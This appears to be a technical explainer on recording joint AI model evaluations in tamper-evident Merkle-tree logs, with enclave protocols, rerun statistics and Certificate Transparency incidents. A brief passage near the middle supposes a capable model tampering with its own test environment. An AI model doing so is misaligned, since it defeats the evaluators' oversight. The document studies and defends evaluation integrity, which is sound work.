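# Tamper-evident logs and confidential ledgers for recording joint AI model evaluations

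## Why a joint evaluation needs a record that neither party controls

A tamper-evident log is a list of records whose structure lets readers detect any later change or deletion. Web browsers already rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites. In a confidential ledger, several protected machines each keep a copy of the record, and the entries can stay encrypted. Both tools could also keep a reliable record of what happens when two organisations that do not trust each other test an AI model together.

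A joint evaluation involves a model owner, a test owner and a host. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret, and often the code that runs the model too. The test owner supplies the test items and wants to keep them secret. The host operates the machine that runs the test, and may be a cloud company or one of the two owners. A run is one execution of the agreed evaluation. An abort ends a run before it releases a result, and a restart is a further execution after an abort.

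Model owners and test owners both have good reasons for secrecy. Weights represent a very large investment, and test items that leak into training data stop measuring anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting deadlock. If the test owner sends prompts through the model owner's ordinary interface, the prompts are exposed in plain text, and the model owner might accidentally keep them despite a contractual promise not to. The alternative is for the model owner to hand over the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Rival states would face a harder version of this problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, imagine governments proving to each other that a model scores below some capability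 threshold without revealing the model or its behaviour.

Keeping an evaluation's contents secret also makes it easy to hide its history. A model owner whose model fails can call the failure a crash and ask for another run, perhaps with a slightly different model. A test owner who wants a striking finding can repeat the test until the model produces something alarming, or swap items after seeing the results of the first set. The host can interfere without seeing anything inside the machine, by switching it off, and a host that is also one of the owners has a motive to do so.

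Evaluations also abort for genuine reasons, such as a machine crash or a dropped network connection. Without a trustworthy record, an honest party cannot show that such a failure caused its restart.

### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. The hash of a model's weights therefore identifies the model without disclosing it. The holder of a private key can add a digital signature to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

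An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host is not supposed to be able to read or change. Trask and colleagues explain how the chip provides this protection. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops.

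The chip hashes each layer of the enclave's software as it loads. The resulting value, called the measurement, identifies exactly what is running. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, and each party checks the statement before sending any secrets. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate. The measurement must match the one the party expects, which the party can compute itself if the public source code builds identically every time. The statement must include a random number that the party has just chosen, which shows that the statement is new. The enclave also puts its own newly made public key in the statement, so only the attested software can read what a party encrypts with that key.

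The scheme still requires some trust, because it fails if the chip's secrets leak or if the manufacturer colludes with the cloud provider. Joint evaluations have a further problem that better protection of the chip's secrets would not solve, because an attestation identifies the software running now but not how many times the same software ran before.

### A protocol for confidential audits

The most complete public design for this kind of test comes from four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. It has an optional preparation stage, in which an enclave shrinks the model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation). The enclave hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one derives from the other. The audit then goes as follows:

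  1. A fresh enclave boots, generates a key pair, and publishes an attestation covering its software and its public key.
  2. The model owner checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in.
  3. The test owner does the same with the audit code and the test data.
  4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops either party's code from interfering with the enclave's own.
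  5. The audit code outputs a single aggregate result.
  6. The enclave hashes the model and the test material, signs a statement that ties those hashes to the result, publishes the result and the statement to a transparency log, and shuts down.

In a final stage, which serves ordinary users, another enclave downloads the published statements, loads the model, and terminates if the model's hash does not match the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, response and audit result.

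The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a multiple-choice knowledge exam (MMLU), a summarisation task and a set of toxic chat messages. Schnabl and colleagues compared the enclave with ordinary processors and a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
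|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, higher-precision model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but according to the prices in the table, that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the enclave's is about 48. Most of the expense comes from running without a GPU, so these figures are a poor guide to costs on current hardware. *Double Blind Evals* cites an overhead below 5% for enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

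The more lasting limitation is that an aborted audit leaves at most the attestation from step 1 in the log, whereas a finished one leaves a result and a signed statement. The attestation contains a key and a measurement, but no run number and no hash of the model or the tests. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of their description, as a detail that real implementations would need, and they exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. A host that cuts the power between steps 4 and 6 is carrying out roughly a denial-of-service attack.

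A reader can count reruns by looking for repeated model hashes only if every run finishes and is published, and the model stays exactly the same. Changing one weight out of billions gives the model a new hash, so two entries for practically the same model look unrelated.

Both owners must send their material into each new enclave, so each should notice a second attempt, unless the host can copy or rewind an enclave that already holds both secrets. But an owner who notices may not be able to prove it to anyone else. A test owner who remembers three uploads has only its own notes as evidence, which it could have edited, and a regulator or customer sees only the one published result. The two owners may also share an interest in a favorable result, as when a developer pays its auditor.

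### What hidden reruns do to a result

Suppose a model passes 20% of independent runs. It fails a single run with probability 0.8 and fails five in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance of at least one pass in five is therefore

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

With ten attempts, the probability rises to 89%. Repeated runs can also work against the model owner. A model that passes 80% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least one of five runs, which helps a test owner who is looking for a failure.

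The calculation assumes that results vary from run to run. They often do, because models usually generate text partly at random, and an evaluation may draw its items from a larger pool or use an inconsistent grader. If the model, items and scoring are all fixed and deterministic, a cheating party would have to change something between attempts to get a different result.

A published pass can mislead a reader who doesn't know about earlier attempts. Suppose a sound model would pass 90% of runs and a weak one 20%, and the published score is a pass. If the model was run only once, that pass is 4.5 times as likely to come from the sound model. If the pass is the best of five hidden attempts, the ratio drops to about 1.5, so the result is very weak evidence that the model is sound. If the reader can see that the five attempts were four failures and then a pass, the evidence points strongly to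 the weak model. The weak model produces that sequence with probability 0.8^4 × 0.2, about 8%, and the sound model with probability 0.1^4 × 0.9, about 0.009%, so the sequence is some 900 times as likely to come from the weak model.

### Evidence of selective reporting

The clearest evidence that developers test repeatedly and publish selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited data from about two million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let a few companies test many private variants at once, with no obligation to publish the scores. Of the private variants tested between January and March 2025, it traced 27 to Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta tested 16 more on a separate leaderboard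 for image tasks.

To measure the benefit, the team submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as they should for identical models, so luck alone was enough to move a model up the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

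Singh and colleagues showed that companies made heavy use of private testing and had the opportunity to withhold bad scores. They could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they could not show which bad scores, if any, a company withheld. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their first recommendation was to make every submitted result permanently public, with no option to withdraw it.

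Elsewhere, there is often no second party's result to compare with a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. It also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them, and that developers' reports on their own models were the least complete. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The cards cover what evaluators publish and leave pilot runs and commitments made before a run to other mechanisms, such as preregistration.

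### Enclave evaluations so far

Enclaves have moved from prototypes to real models in about two years. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on other people's private data, tested the procedure on an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they kept the stakes low by using GPT-2, an old public model, instead of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of the institute's secret tests. The exercise took 28 minutes. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and nearly all the rest was spent on people reviewing and approving the plan.

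Participants in that pilot could review every action in the project in a "distributed log" before giving final approval. The account does not explain what would stop someone from altering the log, or whether it would record a run that failed partway through. The enclave shut down after delivering the result, and its remaining state was lost.

The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the benchmark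 consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that also protect both developers and data owners.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the 2026 pilot, acknowledges that some of Google's code was not available for inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The machine ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so one company owned the model, provided the cloud and took part in the checking. In the general procedure, the only special privilege of the party that launches the enclave is the power to turn it off, and the parties may agree that only one of them receives the result. The report describes no log of runs, aborts or restarts.

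Trask and colleagues speculate at the end of their paper that if a highly capable model tried to tamper with its own test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. Such an abort would be the most important finding of the evaluation, but under the present procedure it could look like any other crash.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that process users' prompts inside enclaves, with public logs of attestations and code changes. An auditor can use these logs to check later what software ran on a given day. A joint evaluation's log must also record the number of attempts and how each one ended.

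### What the record has to do

If either owner kept the record, it could delete an awkward entry, and so could the host. An enclave would be more neutral, but it loses the contents of its memory when it stops. A trusted third party would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues point out how hard it is to find an institution that all major powers would trust. The alternative is a record that lets others detect cheating by its keeper, so that they don't have to trust the keeper very much. Such a record has to meet five requirements.

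  1. It must be complete. Every start needs an entry, made before anyone can know how the run will go, and every start needs a matching end, whether a result or an abort. A start with no end is then itself a warning. Changing the model slightly must not be enough to begin a fresh, unconnected history.
  2. It must be ordered. Four failures followed by a pass mean something different from a pass followed by four failures, and readers need to know whether the owners fixed the model and the test items before the first run or after it.
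  3. It must be unalterable, in the practical sense that nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. No software can stop an operator from wiping its own disks, but a Merkle tree, which condenses a whole list into one hash, lets readers detect the change.
  4. It must be the same for all readers. Otherwise an operator could show the test owner a history with three runs and a regulator a history with one, and each copy would look perfectly consistent on its own.
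  5. It must be silent about contents. The entries have to identify the model and the tests precisely enough to expose a substitution, without revealing weights, prompts or answers. This requirement pulls against the others, since even the times of entries and the length of a run can give something away.

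## How a Merkle tree proves that entries are present and unaltered

The simplest way to make a list tamper-evident is to chain its entries together with hashes. The keeper of the list hashes the first entry, hashes the result together with the second entry, and carries on in the same way:

```
C[i] = H(C[i-1] || X[i])
```

Here H is the hash function, X[i] is an entry, C[i] is the value of the chain after that entry, and || joins two strings end to end. A reader who has kept the latest value can recompute the chain from the entries. If anyone has changed, removed or reordered an entry, the result will differ from the value the reader kept.

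To confirm that an old entry in a hash chain is still in place, a reader needs every later entry, or at least a hash of each. In a list of a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average, while a Merkle tree needs only 20. Ralph Merkle proposed the structure in 1979, and the certificate logs that browsers rely on use it.

### Building the tree

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, defined the version of the tree that logs of website certificates use. Engineers usually call the document RFC 6962. It uses the hash function SHA-256, which gives 32-byte results, and two formulas:

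```
leaf(entry)       = H(0x00 || entry)
node(left, right) = H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The tree gets its shape from splitting the list of n entries at the largest power of two smaller than n, with the first part on the left and the rest on the right. Each part splits by the same rule until only single entries remain.

RFC 6962 gives an example with seven entries, d0 to d6. The largest power of two below seven is four, so d0 to d3 go in the left branch and d4 to d6 in the right. The left branch splits into two pairs, and the right branch into a pair and a single entry.

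```
                     root
                 /          \
           k                      l
        /     \                /    \
     g           h           i        j
    / \         / \         / \       |
   a   b       c   d       e   f      |
   d0  d1      d2  d3      d4  d5     d6
```

Each letter stands for a hash. For example, c = leaf(d2), d = leaf(d3), h = node(c, d), k = node(g, h) and root = node(k, l). The last entry has no partner at the lowest level, so its leaf hash, j, joins the tree one level up.

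Changing any entry, or the order of the entries, changes the root. Suppose d2 records that the first run of a joint evaluation aborted, and d3 records the start of the second run. Editing one word of d2 changes c, which changes h, k and the root. Swapping d2 and d3 also changes the root, because node(c, d) and node(d, c) are different hashes.

Adding an entry to the log does not require recomputing every hash. An eighth entry would be paired with j, and only the hashes on the path from there to the root would change. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced a very similar tree, called a history tree. The paper describes a hash such as k as frozen, because its branch is full and later entries cannot affect it.

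The two prefixes stop anyone from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without them, an entry and a pair of hashes would be hashed in the same way. Someone could then make a list of two entries, the 64-byte strings g || h and i || j. Their leaf hashes would be k and l, so this list would have the same root as the seven-entry one, and a root would no longer identify a single list. With the prefixes, the inputs for leaves and nodes start with different bytes, so a leaf and a node can have the same hash only through a collision, where two different inputs give the same output.

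### The checkpoint

Because anyone could produce an unsigned root, the log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes the signed statement as a checkpoint. Readers need the number because it determines the shape of the tree. Under RFC 6962, the operator also signs a timestamp, which must be later than the one on the previous checkpoint.

*Transparency Log Checkpoints* sets out a newer format with three mandatory lines of text: a name for the log, the number of entries and the root. Its example checkpoint, for a log of 20,852,163 entries, is about 200 characters long including the signature. None of the three lines gives a time, so an evaluation log in this format would have to put times in its entries or get them from outside the log.

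A log's operator must never sign two contradictory checkpoints. If it does, a reader who obtains both can use the operator's signatures as evidence of the contradiction, and the operator cannot disown them.

### Proving that an entry is present

A regulator who holds the checkpoint for the seven-entry log might want to confirm that the log includes the start of the second run. The operator, or anyone else with a copy of the log, sends the entry d3, its position (3, counting from zero) and the inclusion proof [c, g, l]. The regulator then rebuilds the path from the entry to the root.

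| Regulator receives | Regulator computes |
|---|---|
| the entry d3 | leaf(d3) = d |
| c | node(c, d) = h |
| g | node(g, h) = k |
| l | node(k, l) = root |

If the last value equals the root in the checkpoint, d3 is the log's fourth entry. The regulator has received three hashes instead of the six other entries. The proof doesn't need a separate signature, because a wrong hash anywhere in it would produce the wrong root.

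The regulator must also know whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the successor to RFC 6962, gives the procedure. The verifier writes the position in binary and reads the digits from last to first. A 1 means the supplied hash goes on the left, and a 0 means it goes on the right. Position 3 is 011, so c and g go on the left and l goes on the right. An extra rule handles incomplete branches by comparing the position with the number of entries. It applies to d6, whose proof is only [i, k], with both hashes on the left.

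The verifier rejects a proof if the position lies beyond the end of the list or the number of hashes is wrong. The verifier needs these checks because the proof covers an entry's position as well as its contents, so an operator cannot change the order of the runs.

### Proving that nothing has changed

An inclusion proof covers one entry in one checkpoint. A reader who returns later also needs to know that the log has only grown since then. Suppose the test owner saved a checkpoint just after the abort, when the log had three entries, and now receives one for a log of seven.

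The three-entry tree splits into a pair and a single entry, so its root is node(g, c). In the seven-entry tree, c is lower down, as part of h. The old tree is therefore not a branch of the new one, so the consistency proof, [c, d, g, l], has to include enough hashes to rebuild both roots. The test owner starts with c and keeps two working values, one for each root.

| Hash supplied | Working value for the old root | Working value for the new root |
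|---|---|---|
| c | c | c |
| d | c | node(c, d) = h |
| g | node(g, c) = old root | node(g, h) = k |
| l | unchanged | node(k, l) = new root |

The first result must equal the root in the saved checkpoint, and the second must equal the root in the new one. Both calculations use the hashes c and g, which together fix the first three entries. The other two hashes, d and l, cover only entries the operator added after the saved checkpoint.

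Suppose the operator has replaced d2, the record of the abort, with something harmless. The new tree then contains a different hash in place of c. The test owner can reproduce the old root only with the original c and the new root only with its replacement, but has to use one supplied value for both, so the check fails. Deleting d2 fails for the same reason, because another entry would then occupy its position. Restoring a backup from before the abort and continuing from there would also fail, because no proof can connect the abandoned history to the new one.

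The consistency proof from four entries to seven is shorter, just [l], because the first four entries fill the left branch and the saved root is therefore k. Once readers have verified the new checkpoint, they can discard the old one, so following a log for years takes very little storage.

This protection depends on someone keeping the earlier checkpoint and asking for the proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that if an operator knows nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can freely change the entries beneath it. They therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to independent auditors immediately, so that the submitter cannot later help the operator erase the entry. The same precaution would suit a joint evaluation, where the party that submits the record of an abort may also benefit from its removal. The other owner therefore needs a copy of the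 checkpoint straight away.

### The size of the proofs

An inclusion proof for a log of n entries contains at most one hash for each level of the tree, which is log2 n rounded up. A consistency proof can contain one more. For example, the proof that a log of seven entries extends its earlier three-entry version contains four hashes, the maximum for that size. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to each maximum. The figures below assume 32-byte hashes, and for the chain they give the average amount of data needed to check a randomly chosen entry.

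| Entries in the log | Hash chain | Merkle inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 hashes, 16 KB | up to 10 hashes, 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 500,000 hashes, 16 MB | up to 20 hashes, 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 500 million hashes, 16 GB | up to 30 hashes, 960 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach tested their history tree on 80 million events from system logs. A proof that any one event was present took about 3 KB, whereas they calculated that a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, with most of that time spent signing a new checkpoint for every event. The rate rose to 10,500 events a second when other machines did the signing. Either rate would be enough for an evaluation log, which needs an entry only when something starts, stops or produces a result.

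A chain has the advantage that adding an entry takes a single hash, however long the list is. Other researchers have tried to keep this advantage with skip lists, which add shortcuts that jump over many entries. But the shortcuts create several routes to the same entry, and a dishonest operator could make those routes inconsistent. Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor new to the log would have to receive every entry to rule this out.

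A hash chain might be enough for a single evaluation, since there may be only a few dozen entries and both owners will want to read all of them. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains are practical when there are few events or when every auditor receives everything anyway. The tree is more useful when many evaluations share a log. A regulator can then check one published result with less than a kilobyte of hashes, without downloading the records of everyone else's tests. A shared log also has more readers who keep checkpoints, so the operator has less chance of rewriting part of it unnoticed.

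The tree also reduces the number of signatures needed, since one signature on a checkpoint covers every entry below it. This matters more as engineers adopt signatures designed to resist quantum computers, because these signatures are much longer than older ones. An ML-DSA-65 signature, for example, takes up 3,309 bytes according to the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), or about five times as much as an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries. The July 2026 version of that draft standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), proposes website certificates with built-in public logging, partly to reduce this overhead.

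### Why a forged proof needs a collision

Anyone who could forge a proof could also find a collision in the hash function. Suppose an operator wants to convince a reader that another entry, x, is in d3's place. It supplies three hashes of its own choosing, c*, g* and l*. The reader computes h* from c* and leaf(x), then k* from g* and h*, and finds that node(k*, l*) equals the genuine root, which is also node(k, l).

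  1. If k* differs from k, or l* differs from l, then two different inputs have given the same root. That is a collision.
  2. If they are the same, then node(g*, h*) and node(g, h) both equal k. Either their inputs differ, which is a collision, or g* = g and h* = h.
  3. The same reasoning applies to h. Either there is a collision, or c* = c and leaf(x) = leaf(d3).
  4. Since x and d3 are different entries, leaf(x) = leaf(d3) is itself a collision.

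The forger must therefore have produced a collision at one of the four levels, and anyone who holds the genuine entries can find it by working down from the root. For SHA-256, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^128 hash computations, far more than any computer could carry out.

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, turned this reasoning into formal proofs. They define three things that a malicious operator should be unable to do:

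  - present two different lists of entries that match the same checkpoint;
  - present a list that matches a checkpoint, along with a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the list;
  - present two checkpoints joined by a valid consistency proof, with a list matching each, where the earlier list is not the beginning of the later one.

For each of the three, they give an algorithm that extracts a collision from a successful attack. The extra work grows at most with the square of the list's length, so an attack would be a practical way to find collisions. When the algorithm compares two lists of different lengths, it can find a leaf in one tree where the other has a node. The prefixes make the first bytes of the two inputs differ, so equal hashes are a collision. Without them, the hashes could be equal simply because the inputs were the same string.

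Crosby and Wallach had already proved related results, but Dowling and colleagues note that these assume the operator computed each root from a real list of entries. A dishonest operator could instead choose 32 random bytes for l, compute a root from k and l, and sign it. The consistency proof from four entries to seven would pass, even though l was not computed from any entries. The later theorems avoid this assumption by requiring the operator to present lists that match its checkpoints. In practice, someone therefore has to download all the entries and rebuild the root from them. Both owners could easily do that for the log of a single evaluation.

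The proofs also assume that it is hard to find any two inputs with the same hash. This is a stronger assumption than that it is hard to match a hash someone else has chosen. It is needed because a party that writes its own entries could otherwise prepare two versions with the same hash and swap them later. RFC 6962 required every log to use SHA-256. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues let each log choose from a list of acceptable hash functions, so new logs can use a different one if SHA-256 weakens.

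### False, missing and conflicting entries

A false entry gets the same proofs as a true one. Crosby and Wallach trust parties to follow the rules when they submit events, and acknowledge that a malicious party could insert garbage. Certificate logs can tolerate false entries because a fraudulent certificate is better logged than not, since the website's owner then has a chance to notice it. Some false entries in an evaluation log can be caught the same way, since a model owner would recognise a run that it never agreed to. But if a host cuts the power and records a hardware fault, neither owner can tell from the entry that the reason is false.

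The tree also cannot show that an event was never entered. The seven-entry log has the same root whether seven things happened or nine. Dowling and colleagues observe that a log's operator could leave out an entry even after promising to include it, and that cryptography cannot prevent this. A signed promise would at least be evidence of the omission, but a host that wants to hide a run would submit nothing, so there would be no promise.

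The tree also doesn't guarantee that everyone sees the same root. An operator could maintain two trees, one with the aborted run and one without, and sign checkpoints for both. Every inclusion and consistency proof would pass for a reader who only ever saw one of them. Laurie and colleagues concede in version 2.0 that this weakness forces users of their logs to treat each log as a trusted third party. The theorems of Dowling and colleagues don't remove the problem, because their model assumes that readers eventually share every checkpoint they receive.

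## Certificate Transparency in practice: promises, monitoring and log failures

Merkle-tree logs have been in heavy use for website certificates for more than a decade. An organisation called a certificate authority issues each certificate to confirm that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. If an authority makes a mistake, or an attacker breaks into it, someone can obtain a certificate for a website they don't control and intercept its visitors' traffic. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, notes that before 2013 an attacker could use such a certificate against a small number of people without the attack ever becoming widely known. McPherrin works on the logs of Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues most of the web's certificates.

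Certificate Transparency, which a team led by Google introduced in 2013, puts certificates in public logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for. An authority can still issue a bad certificate but can no longer easily keep it secret.

### The path of one certificate

RFC 6962 and the browsers' rules together produce the following sequence:

  1. The authority writes a precertificate. This has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority's signature on it is binding, so issuing a bad precertificate counts as issuing a bad certificate.
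  2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates linking it to a root certificate that each log accepts. The chain keeps out spam and shows who is to blame for a bad entry.
  3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. In this statement, the log's operator promises to add the entry to the tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours.
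  4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
  5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the timestamps and rejects the certificate if it has too few.
  6. Before the merge delay runs out, the log adds the entry to its tree and signs a checkpoint that covers it.
  7. Monitors download the new entry and check it.

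Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two embedded timestamps for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones. The timestamps must come from different logs run by at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks. For years, the main penalty for leaving a certificate out of the logs was that browsers rejected it. Chrome now also requires authorities to log every website certificate, with a deadline of June 15, 2026, according to customer guidance from DigiCert, another authority that runs logs.

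A monitor is a program that follows a log and checks all of it. Under the procedure in RFC 6962 (Laurie et al.), the monitor fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies its signature, downloads the new entries, and confirms that they produce the signed root. It can also search the entries for particular website names and alert the sites' owners. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes the monitor Google runs for Chrome. Chrome tolerates 1% downtime but no errors in a log's contents, and its engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

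### A promise of inclusion and a proof of it

A browser can accept a certificate in step 5 before the log has added it to the tree in step 6. The timestamp shows that the operator received the entry and promised to publish it, but only an inclusion proof shows that the entry is in the tree. During the merge delay, nobody can distinguish an honest log from one whose operator plans to drop the entry. Once the delay has passed, anyone with the timestamp can demand an inclusion proof. If the operator cannot supply one, its signature on the timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise.

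A log's promise to publish a certificate is useful only if someone checks that the certificate appears. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* points out that repeatedly submitting test certificates and looking for them in the log verifies it only when there is no malice. A dishonest operator could publish the test certificates and omit the one it wanted to hide. As a safeguard, Chrome used to require a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. It began auditing timestamps in March 2021 and dropped the requirement in April 2022.

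A promise to add entries within 24 hours would be nearly useless for recording the start of an AI evaluation. The 2024 enclave pilot with GPT-2 took 71 seconds, excluding human review, so an operator could delay the first entry for about 1,200 runs of that length without breaking the promise. A party colluding with the operator could see the results before deciding which runs to record.

### Static logs

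Merge delays also caused trouble for honest operators. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that important logs missed the merge deadline several times, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log. Under the old design, Let's Encrypt kept its logs in relational databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, at a cloud cost approaching seven figures a year. Readers who tried to download everything could overload the logs.

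A newer design, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the log as ordinary files called tiles. Each full tile holds 256 entries, or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. Readers download the tiles they need and work out the proofs themselves, so the operator doesn't have to compute a separate answer for each request. Full tiles never change, which makes them easy to copy and cache. In McPherrin's year-long trial of three such logs, a single server handled all the writing for each log. Valsorda estimated that running a similar log would cost about $10,000 a year in total.

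Static logs keep the signed timestamp but add the entry's position in the log. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* gives an example timestamp from July 2026 that decodes to position 346,277,125. The position makes a broken promise easier to prove, because an inclusion proof for a different entry at that position is enough. With a timestamp without a position, showing that an entry is missing may require a copy of the whole log.

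An entry's assigned position is not quite an inclusion proof, because an operator could assign the position first and publish the tiles and checkpoint afterwards, as McPherrin explained in the discussion under *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025). Sunlight, the software Let's Encrypt uses, finishes adding an entry before it returns the timestamp, but Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of up to one minute.

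Chrome accepted static logs from March 2025, but required each certificate to also have a timestamp from an old-style log. In November 2025, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed removing this requirement, and Chrome's current policy no longer contains it. Let's Encrypt now runs only static logs. Different operators often run the same software. In March 2026, *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026) found that most operators used either Sunlight or Google's TesseraCT. Cloudflare had written its own software, but Chrome had rejected its logs because of intermittent outages.

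An outage is much less serious for a log that makes no advance promises. Van Pelt (2026) reported in *halloumi2026h1 issue* that IPng Networks' Halloumi 2026h1 log returned errors when it had trouble storing entries in March 2026. A certificate authority that gets an error can use another log.

### How three logs failed

On June 30, 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter raised an alert about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log because the root it calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the signed root. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021), who wrote Cert Spotter, traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. Ayer flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn and found that one change produced the hash in the tree, which starts with the byte b6 instead of b7. The likely cause was a cosmic ray or a hardware fault.

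DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding an entry that produced the wrong hash was computationally infeasible, and correcting the hash would have meant signing a second root for a tree size it had already signed. Ayer pointed out in a message to the browsers' mailing list that the damaged entry's timestamp could also no longer be audited, because the entry's correct hash was not in the tree. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

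Another DigiCert log, CT2, failed in 2020 after attackers reached it and other systems through a flaw in SaltStack, a tool for managing servers, according to Böck (2020) in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised*. DigiCert (2020) said the log's signing key might have been exposed but did not believe anyone had misused it. It told certificate authorities to replace any timestamp the log had issued after 5 p.m. Mountain time on May 2, made the log read-only on May 3, and announced that it would retire the log on May 19. DigiCert had planned to stop signing with CT2 on May 1 but postponed this after feedback from the industry.

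Someone with a log's key can forge timestamps, with any date, for entries that were never in the log. Chrome nevertheless continued to count CT2's older timestamps towards the minimum number a certificate needed. This was safe because the certificate also needed a timestamp from a log in good standing, so the stolen key alone could not get a hidden certificate accepted. An evaluation log with one key would lack this protection. After a theft, a dishonest operator could also blame the thief for contradictory checkpoints that the operator had signed itself.

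A software bug caused the third failure. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page (2025) records that TesseraCT put incorrect data into the tree of IPng's halloumi2026h2 log at entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. IPng launched its Halloumi logs on August 24, 2025, and retired this one on September 8. A new log, halloumi2026h2a, took over the same range of certificates, and IPng archived the old one with its entries and checkpoint.

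None of these incidents involved an operator trying to hide an entry. They show that the checks can catch very small accidental errors in very large logs, but they are weaker evidence that the checks would catch a deliberate omission that an operator tried to conceal.

### Why operators replace a damaged log

Operators can fix some faults without changing any signed root, as was possible in two incidents. In March 2022, Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data from Google's copy (incident report *Oak 2022*, 2022). In August 2025, Ayer noticed that Cloudflare's logs were storing incomplete certificate chains. Valenta explained in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025) that Cloudflare could rewrite the files because the tree's hashes did not cover the chain field.

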